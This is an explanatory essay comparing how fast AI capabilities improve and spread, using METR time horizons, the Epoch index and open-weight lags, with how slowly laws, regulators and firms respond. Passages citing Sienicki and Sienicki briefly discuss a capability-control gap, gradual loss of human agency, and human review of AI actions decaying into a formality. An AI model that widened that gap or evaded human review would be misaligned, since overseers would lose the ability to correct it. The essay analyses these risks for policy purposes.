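# The Speed of AI-Driven Change and the Response Time of Human Institutions

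## The two rates being compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve within months, while the institutions that have to deal with the consequences often need years to respond. An institution here is any body or set of rules through which people decide together, such as a legislature, regulator, court, standards body, company or treaty system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, lists this mismatch among the institutional challenges of managing AI's risks. According to the report, the best systems get significantly better from one month to the next, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, so the technology can change while lawmakers are still working. The general claim that technology changes faster than the laws and regulations for it is called the pacing problem.

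People compare the two rates partly because of the possibility of a takeoff, the transition from AI with modest influence to AI powerful enough to transform or control the world's course. If a takeoff came quickly, the usual practice of legislating after harm occurs might fail. But the comparison applies just as well to everyday matters such as scam calls or the retraining of clerks.

### Capability, deployment and impact

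The question of how fast AI is changing has at least three answers, and computer programming is a good field for comparing them because researchers have measured each one there.

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tries it, whether or not anybody uses it that way. METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI models, expresses programming capability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR mostly pays human experts to do the tasks while being timed, runs the AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about four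 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. This is a 180-fold increase in three years, but the later figure is very uncertain, with a METR confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

Deployment means putting a system to use, whether inside or outside the company that built it. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Who is using AI to code?* that, in the United States, AI writes 29% of functions in the programming language Python. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million code submissions by 160,097 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work.

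Impact is the change that deployed AI makes in output, jobs, security or institutions. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active user from a year earlier. Developers with every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits (bundles of related changes), worked on 1.5 times as many projects, and put out 1.3 times as many releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

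Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the human stages of the work, such as reviewing code before it goes into a product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means, roughly, that a large increase in AI output can make up for only a small reduction in human effort. Their data measure software quality only indirectly and leave out most software that companies write for their own use, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

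The figures come from different populations and periods, so dividing one by another would be a mistake. But they do show how two people can disagree completely about the speed of AI while both have their facts right. Which rate matters depends on the danger. A labour ministry can reasonably watch impact. A cyberattack needs only one competent user, so a new capability might have an impact almost at once, and wide deployment would be the wrong measure for an authority to wait for.

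### Response time and the window

Response time is the time from a change in AI to the moment an adequate response takes effect. Detection, its opening stage, ends when somebody in a position to act knows about the change and sees that it matters. Agreement ends when enough of the people whose consent is necessary accept that something has to happen. Decision is the formal act: a statute, a court ruling, a regulator's order, a vote of a company's board. Implementation runs from there until people actually behave differently. If the stages follow one another,

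response time = detection + agreement + decision + implementation.

If they overlap, because officials draft a rule while others still argue about the need for it, the total is shorter than the sum.

Economists have long divided delays in economic policy similarly, into the time it takes to recognise a need, the time to act on it and the time before the action has an effect. For AI with a physical body, such as robots, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) proposes a practical version for a single industry: how long the effects of deployment take to become reliably visible, how long institutions then take to begin a substantive response, and how long support takes to reach the affected workers or regions. The paper defines governance lag as a delay together with a "capability mismatch", meaning that a response may arrive and still be unable to deal with the problem. The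 definition of response time includes the word "adequate" to exclude such responses.

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, but in early 2026 Bengio and colleagues thought it was too soon to assess in detail how legal requirements of this kind would affect actual risk.

Public health officials time their responses stage by stage. Under the 7-1-7 target, which Frieden and colleagues proposed in 2021, health services should detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one more, and complete the early response within another seven. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, a study of past events in five countries, found medians of six days for detection, zero for notification and eight for the early response. These medians met or nearly met the targets, but only a minority of events met all three, since one slow stage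 is enough to miss. Delays can also add up, as they did in the 2013 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* recounts that health workers misdiagnosed the disease for months, and that a coordinated response did not start immediately even after they had identified it.

Policymakers could shorten the wait by acting on thinner evidence, but they may then entrench measures that do not work. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, because waiting for conclusive data may also leave society exposed.

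Response time should be compared with the window, which is the time between the first usable sign of a change and the point after which a response no longer helps. Response time starts with the change itself, but the window starts only at the first usable sign. Suppose that a company builds a dangerous capability in January, that the first usable sign appears in April, and that a response helps only if it takes effect within 12 months of that sign. The window closes the following April. A response that takes 18 months from the original change arrives in July, three months late. For the first three of those 18 months, nobody outside the company could have known about the capability. A faster parliament would not have shortened that initial delay, but requiring the company to report the capability might have.

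### What happens during a 24-month response

Many measures of AI grow by doubling. If a quantity doubles every D months and a response takes T months to take effect, the quantity grows by a factor of 2 to the power T/D in that time. Doubling times of seven and four months are useful illustrations. METR's time horizons have doubled every six to seven months over the long run, according to a January 2026 note by one of the measure's main authors, published by METR (2026). The note also reports about sixfold growth in the preceding nine months, which works out to a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

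| Length of response | Growth if the quantity doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| 36 months | 35-fold | 512-fold |

Growth stays under fourfold only if a response takes less than two doubling times, which is 14 months if the doubling time is seven months and 8 months if it is four. For a response of fixed length, halving the doubling time squares the growth factor.

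The table assumes a constant doubling time, but that may change. In November 2026 METR reported, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers have to take much of this on trust. If the doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.5 halfway through a 24-month response, growth over the whole period would be about 35-fold instead of 11-fold.

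The table does not measure harm, and a system with a 64-fold longer time horizon is not 64 times as dangerous or as useful. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and METR warns against reading it as how long a system can work alone. Doubling the horizon also does not double the share of work that AI can take over. One reason, according to the METR note, is that an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more labour. Some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Horizons for tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

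Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside AI companies to estimate the horizon on their staff's real tasks at an 80% success rate. He puts it at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after some adjustments of his own, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks are more than 30 times higher. If he is right, the table exaggerates what matters in practice, at least for research work. For particular dangers, the table could instead understate what matters. When the harm depends on a system finishing a whole dangerous task, a modest gain in capability that gets it past the last obstacle would matter more than the growth factor suggests.

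### A lag and a widening gap

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) compares the typical time between consequential changes to deployed AI systems with the time it takes to assess such a change and implement an adequate response. If changes come more often than responses can follow, there is a lag. The paper also defines a capability–control gap, G, as the consequential capabilities of AI systems minus the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. A lag alone does not show that G is growing or that control over AI is being lost, because existing restrictions may already cover the change, and because whoever controls deployment can postpone it until a response is ready.

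*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on accountability at the leading AI laboratories, argues that building systems faster than anyone can check them is a choice and that the limits of science do not force it on anyone. That seems right, but according to the same paper, outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. The option to postpone deployment therefore belongs largely to the developer, and a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

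A widening gap does not necessarily mean that control is inadequate, because safeguards may have margin to spare. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a constant gap may have been unsafe from the start, and that a narrowing gap may still be too wide. They also admit that there is no common scale for subtracting control from capability, so G is only shorthand for a comparison.

Whether the gap between AI capability and the rules is widening depends on how it is measured. Suppose that the rules in force always suit the AI of 24 months ago, and that capability doubles every seven months. Today's capability is then always about 11 times the capability that the rules suit, so the gap is constant as a ratio. The absolute difference, however, doubles every seven months, even though the lag stays at 24 months. Anyone who claims that institutions are falling further behind should therefore say what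 they are measuring and how much margin there was to begin with.

### Three hard cases

Speed and adequacy come apart most clearly in cases where one would expect the comparison of rates to mislead.

Institutions can respond faster when an existing rule already covers a change. If criminals start using a new AI tool for fraud within weeks of its release, legislators do not need to draft a new law, because fraud is already a crime whatever tool is used. Agreement and decision take no time, so the response time includes only detection and enforcement. Bengio and colleagues note that tort, criminal and contract law already apply to AI companies. They are less sure how well this works, since victims may be unable to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. A rule can also stop covering what it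 was meant to cover, even if its text stays the same. Some current rules impose duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve performance by using more computing power when the model is answering, which such a threshold does not count.

The opposite case is slow change that nobody responds to. Suppose that officials and firms hand over decisions to AI systems a little at a time for 20 years, until they can no longer take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this kind of gradual loss of human agency as a route to disaster that requires no acute incident. Any parliament could act within 20 years, but if the stage of agreement never ends, the response time is infinite and exceeds any window. Someone who compared only the speeds would miss this danger. The scenario is not far-fetched, because companies have less reason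 to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

The most awkward case for the definition is a stream of small changes that an institution could handle individually but not together. Such changes are hard to detect because no single step looks like an event. According to *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, labour institutions are organised around jobs and firms, while embodied AI often replaces tasks within jobs and lets firms reorganise work bit by bit. Capacity is also a problem. If a regulator can finish ten assessments a month but receives 15 new cases, 60 cases are waiting after a year, and a new one waits six months before anybody opens the file. Each assessment takes as long as it did before, but the response time has grown by half a year.

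So an institution's response time varies with its workload, and a figure for it means little unless the workload is also given. It also matters what happens to work beyond the institution's capacity. In the software data, code that reviewers have no time for can wait, which may partly explain why releases rose so much less than lines of code. Where the extra work cannot wait, people approve it without proper review. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that speed, complexity and the volume of decisions can undermine human review of AI actions until approval becomes a formality.

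### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to substitute for human researchers could drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, the bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later, the Second World War would last about seven months, and astronauts would walk on the moon in mid-1929.

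The Cuban missile crisis, in this version, begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to reply to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who argued against launching a nuclear torpedo from his submarine, has less than an hour to persuade a captain who wrongly believes that war has broken out. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations and believed that a decision within 24 hours would have led to a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

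Taken literally, the story speeds up every process in history tenfold, including people's thinking, so the same events would follow in the same order and nobody would notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point themselves and attribute the harm to what they call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but human thought, learning and conversation do not. In their second version of the story, technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. The table above also depends on this asymmetry. Growth during a response depends on the ratio T/D, so speeding up both sides tenfold changes nothing, whereas speeding up only the technology makes a 24-month response equivalent to one of 20 years.

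The premise of a tenfold speed-up is open to dispute, and even its proponents expect progress to speed up more in mathematics and computer science than in fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. They claim that human decision-making would struggle to keep up, not that faster progress would be worse overall. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) likewise says that human and institutional responses may not accelerate along with AI, and adds that haste can lead to overly broad or unenforceable restrictions.

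AI may well speed up the parts of an institution's response that consist of reading, analysis and drafting, and MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that AI advisers might help significantly. Other parts run on fixed schedules that better analysis does not shorten. They give the example of COVID-19 vaccine approval in the United States, where a key advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They suggest that one possible reason is a rule requiring the Food and Drug Administration to announce such meetings at least 15 calendar days ahead. If technology moved ten times faster, those 15 days would bring as much technical change as 150 days do now.

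## How fast AI capabilities improve and spread

METR's series of time horizons, which covers models from 2019 to late 2026, is the best record of how fast any aspect of AI technology is changing. METR has published at least three doubling times for the series, and people often quote one without saying which. The doubling times differ because of how METR builds the measure.

### From human working time to a horizon

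METR's suite has about 230 tasks, which take a person from one second to more than 20 hours. Most are problems in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity that a program can score. The people used to measure the human times have about five years of relevant experience on average but no prior context for each task, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours for a skilled person new to the project, though someone who already knows the code might need much less.

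METR marks each of a system's several attempts at a task as a pass or a fail. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results. In a slightly simplified form, if a task takes a person time t, the system's probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a β of 0.6, this is about a tenth of h, so a system with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of about one hour. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is also roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon.

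A model with a 50% success rate can succeed every time at some tasks and fail every time at others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The table lists some of the leading systems. The figures in all but the last row come from the version of the measure that METR (2026) released in January.

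| System | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

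In March, METR removed a term it had mistakenly left in the fit, which had made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Only the figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

METR extended the series on 20 November 2026 with results from a new set of evaluations, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures second-hand, from the news outlet The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

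That is faster than at least one well-informed forecaster expected. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, the length of a working week. By early March, she already thought this forecast was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

### Seven months or three

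The doubling time depends mainly on the year the trend line starts, and less on the set of tasks. In January METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and calculated the trend with each version. The last column shows the newer doubling times as yearly growth.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
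| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The top row shows the well-known figure of seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, already noted that the trend might have accelerated since 2024. The agreement between old and new tasks in that row is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning those models.

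The lower rows are based on little data. METR re-estimated only 14 models on the new tasks, and only 11 of those were the best of their time. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models had not changed. METR believes the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023 but no interval for the trend since 2024.

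Another reason to be careful with the short doubling times is that some doublings are easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes, and rises close to steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models of 2024 were crossing this easier range, so a trend line that starts there includes some of the easier doublings.

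But the fast pace continued after the easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of one hour, was already past that stretch in February 2025, and a year later Opus 4.6 had a horizon 12 times as long. That is a doubling about every three months and a week. A lower estimate of seven hours for Opus 4.6, explained below, gives a doubling time of about four months. Both results are near the 3.6 months in Faisal's account of the November update. A doubling time of three to four and a half months therefore describes the recent past better than seven months, which averages a slower period with a faster one. The fit cannot show how long the faster period will last.

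METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to fields other than software, including self-driving and operating computers through a screen. Time horizons also grew exponentially in these fields, but their lengths differed greatly from field to field.

### Above 16 hours

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. When a system succeeds at nearly every task, there are few failures to fit a curve to. None of the tasks takes people longer than 30 hours, and only 31 take eight hours or more. METR had measured how long people need for only five of those 31, and the times for the rest were estimates.

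The task-length estimates are rough. METR's March note finds that 80% of them fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 16 hours could take anywhere from four hours to 64. The longest estimates are disproportionately overestimates, so the 50% horizons of the best systems are probably somewhat inflated. One attempt to correct for this lowered them by about 30%, although METR could not exclude a reduction of 60% or none at all.

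A few tasks can change a model's measured time horizon substantially. About 15% of METR's task suite is public, and when METR excluded those tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Five public research-engineering tasks, on which the model did very well, accounted for nearly all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine.

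Mistakes on very easy tasks distort the curve too. The fitted formula predicts near-certain success on short tasks, so a few failures on them flatten the whole curve and push its midpoint to the right. When METR replaced every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the hypothetical system was strictly better than the real one. This is an uncomfortable property for a measure of capability, although the other reasonable curves METR tried mostly gave estimates within the published confidence interval.

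The November update added far longer tasks, but the old suite was also limited to problems whose answers a program could check, and developers can train models intensively on such problems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR therefore also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and METR's own staff judged one of them, but the results are consistent with earlier ones, in which AI agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people assessed the work as a whole.

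### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures AI capability without using human working times. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Its statistical model assigns a capability to each AI system and a difficulty to each benchmark, and predicts a score from the difference between the two. The index can therefore compare two systems that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other systems were tested on both benchmarks. Epoch set the index's arbitrary units by assigning 130 to the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

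Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, which is about 70% of the distance between the index's two anchor models. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon in METR's sample. At that ratio, 14 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points would mean one every 3.7 months. These estimates agree well with the recent METR figures, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the five-point ratio itself comes from METR's data and both measures rely heavily on problems with checkable answers. ECI also cannot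 show whether 14 points now represent as large an advance as 14 points two years ago.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say that both metrics have flaws. They distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising the benchmarks of AI research, from the broad ones that economically valuable work requires, and say the narrow ones could speed up without the broad ones. This affects how to read the latest figures, since some of the speed probably comes from AI's help with AI research. METR's redacted report attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to such help, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

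In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a more direct broad test, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### How long a capability stays scarce

At first, only one or two companies have a new capability. Competitors then reproduce it, and before long someone publishes an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) with the same capability. A company can cut off customers who misuse its service by closing their accounts, but no one can withdraw a model from people who have already downloaded it.

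Estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models have come down. Epoch AI's 2024 study *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In late 2025, Epoch used its Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate an average lag of about three months. Because the methods differ, comparing the two estimates doesn't reliably show how much the lag shrank, and an average hides capabilities that open developers have not matched. Another Epoch analysis from 2025 found that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.

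Availability also depends on price. In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed score on each of six benchmarks had fallen by between nine-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest declines were recent, and Epoch doubted whether they would continue. At the median rate, a task that costs $1,000 when a model first manages it would cost $20 a year later and 40 cents after two years. At the slowest rate, it would cost $111 after one year and about $12 after two. But these estimates cover the price per unit of text, and newer models often write much more text before answering, so the cost of a finished task falls more slowly.

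A given level of AI capability has become cheaper, but users who want the best systems are not spending less. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. Companies that can spend this much can use a new capability well before everyone else can afford it.

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, coined the term "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. Toner doubts that governments can stop capabilities from spreading once they become cheap enough to reproduce. She wants governments to use the buffer to prepare, for example by improving the detection of disease outbreaks before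 AI that could help cause one is widely available.

The buffer for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, lasted only 130 days. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and on 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which did about as well as the full version of o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also sold access to R1 at $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Running the full R1 oneself still took a server with several expensive chips, so it was "widely available" in the sense that any competent organisation could run it, but not yet every individual.

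An institution that began responding when o1-preview was released and needed 24 months would have finished in September 2026, about 20 months after the weights of a comparable model became public. The gap was longer for GPT-4. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the first open-weight model of clearly comparable strength, 16 months after GPT-4, so a 24-month response would still have finished eight months too late.

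An institution that misses the buffer may still be able to respond within the window. Hospitals, for example, can still patch their software after criminals have acquired an AI tool for finding flaws in it, though patching earlier would help more. In other cases, the window may close before the buffer does, because the developer itself or a thief with access to its servers can do the damage.

Faster progress at the frontier does not by itself shorten the buffer. If open models stay 12 months behind, every capability takes 12 months to reach them, whether the frontier time horizon doubles every seven months or every 3.6. But faster progress widens the gap between the two groups at any given moment. The frontier horizon is 3.3 times as long as that of open models if it doubles every seven months, and ten times as long if it doubles every 3.6. A government could therefore have the same number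 of months to prepare for a much bigger change.

### Users, firms and earnings

By early 2026 at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. ChatGPT alone had reached 700 million weekly users by the summer of 2025, less than three years after its launch. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists, counted about 18 billion messages a week at that time, or roughly 26 per user. More than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work.

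Firms have been slower to adopt AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use it. In September 2023, 3.7% said they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and 5.4% said so in February 2024. The bureau later widened the question to cover any business function, so newer figures are not comparable with these. The share answering yes to the wider question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to August 2026 articles by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that growth rate, the share would double in a little over two years. The survey counts a firm as a user however little it uses AI, and a firm may not know how its employees use AI through their own accounts.

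McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who saw any effect of AI on their operating earnings stayed at 37%. McKinsey relies on managers' own reports and sells advice on AI, which if anything should make the unchanged earnings figure more credible.

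Time savings may also be too small to affect earnings or working hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average, and neither their earnings nor their recorded hours changed measurably. The data end in 2024, before capable agents existed. However, the software developers studied by Demirer and colleagues did have agents, and the number of releases still grew far less than the amount of code.

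### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that such gaps should be expected and that AI will transform the economy over decades. Their argument can hold even if AI methods improve quickly, because it concerns the later steps of turning a method into a useful product, getting people to use it, and rebuilding organisations' work around it.

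One of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises is that organisations change at a human pace, and their main comparison is electrification. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many simply replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that distributed its power. They gained little. The benefits came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the floor to follow the flow of production, which also required new buildings, new skills and new ways of managing workers. This took about 40 years from the first central power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to surveys of AI use, citing an estimate that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by 2024 but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

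They also expect safety concerns to slow the adoption of AI, most strongly where mistakes do the most harm. They describe a tool for predicting sepsis that the hospital-software company Epic sold in the United States. Outside researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. Such failures, along with the regulation of medicines, vehicles and finance, give people good reason to introduce AI slowly in these fields.

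The remaining premise is that AI developers can learn much of what they need only from real use. No training set or benchmark includes what a law firm knows about its clients or how a particular hospital works. Where failures are dangerous, use has to grow cautiously, so developers learn slowly. Self-driving cars went through more than a decade of limited trials and corrections.

If they are right, very capable AI could arrive soon, but its effects could still take a long time to follow. Ajeya Cotra, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that this combination explains much of the current disagreement about AI's danger. Many people who are relaxed about AI now accept that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human mental work, may be only a few years away, but they do not expect it to change the physical world quickly.

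One objection to the factory comparison is that software needs no new factories. Hundreds of millions of people started using ChatGPT within three years, through browsers and phones they already owned. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, makes a version of this objection, citing professionals who started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. The objection answers the claim that access is the bottleneck. It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who use the factory floor to represent how work is organised, because a company can buy 10,000 subscriptions in an afternoon without changing how it approves a contract.

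A better objection is that AI agents could adapt to the organisations that use them, which electric motors could not do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker". Such a system would read the same messages, join the same meetings and use the same software as an employee, so a firm would need to reorganise no more than it does for a new hire. That would remove most of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and new companies built around agents could take customers from firms that are slow to adopt them.

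Whether agents can fit in this way depends largely on how capable they are, particularly at picking up unwritten knowledge. So far the results favour Narayanan and Kapoor. The models in Hong's test fell short as employees, and those in METR's update fell short on judgement. But the premise that agents lack this capability is also the one that recent progress is weakening fastest. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 23% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March 2026 and 46% in October, though the mix of tasks may have changed in between.

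The premise about organisations has the most support. It fits the Census figures, the flat earnings in McKinsey's survey and the developers whose extra code piled up waiting for human review. Still, two or three years of weak effects are too little evidence to tell whether the change will take eight years or 40, because both would look much the same at this stage. Consumers have also adopted AI too quickly for the whole electrification timetable to apply, even if the comparison holds for how organisations reorganise.

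The evidence for the safety premise is mixed. Rules and liability hold back AI that controls a car or makes a diagnosis on its own. But they do little to stop a doctor from asking a general chatbot about a patient, since no regulator approved the chatbot as a medical device and nobody needs permission to open it. This use spreads before the institution finds out about it, which is nearly the reverse of the cautious introduction that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

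The obstacles that slow AI adoption are weakest inside the AI companies. The staff there know the tools, most of the work is already software, and a failed experiment usually wastes computing time rather than endangering a patient. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms is therefore poor evidence about how quickly AI will change AI research.

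## How long laws, regulators and organisations take to respond

Two proposed explanations for why institutions deal with new technology too late predate today's AI systems. David Collingridge, a technology-policy researcher at Aston University in Britain, gave one in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. The American legal scholar Gary Marchant set out the other, the pacing problem, in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011).

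### Why control comes late

Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but that people cannot know much about the harm it will do until it is in wide use. By then, businesses, habits and other technologies depend on it. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Genus and Stirling quote his conclusion that by the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

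Collingridge called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. In AI, this cost is low for a model that a company runs on its own servers and very high for an open-weight model. He also listed features that make a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power and the space shuttle, and the biggest AI data centres have most of these features too.

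Collingridge did not treat his dilemma as a proof that control is impossible, though people who cite it often do. He thought people could learn enough from earlier decisions of the same kind to avoid the biggest mistakes, and he recommended small steps, several competing options and low fixed costs. Genus and Stirling think his admirers neglect this part of his work, though they also note that he gave little guidance on how the people affected by a technology could get a real say in it.

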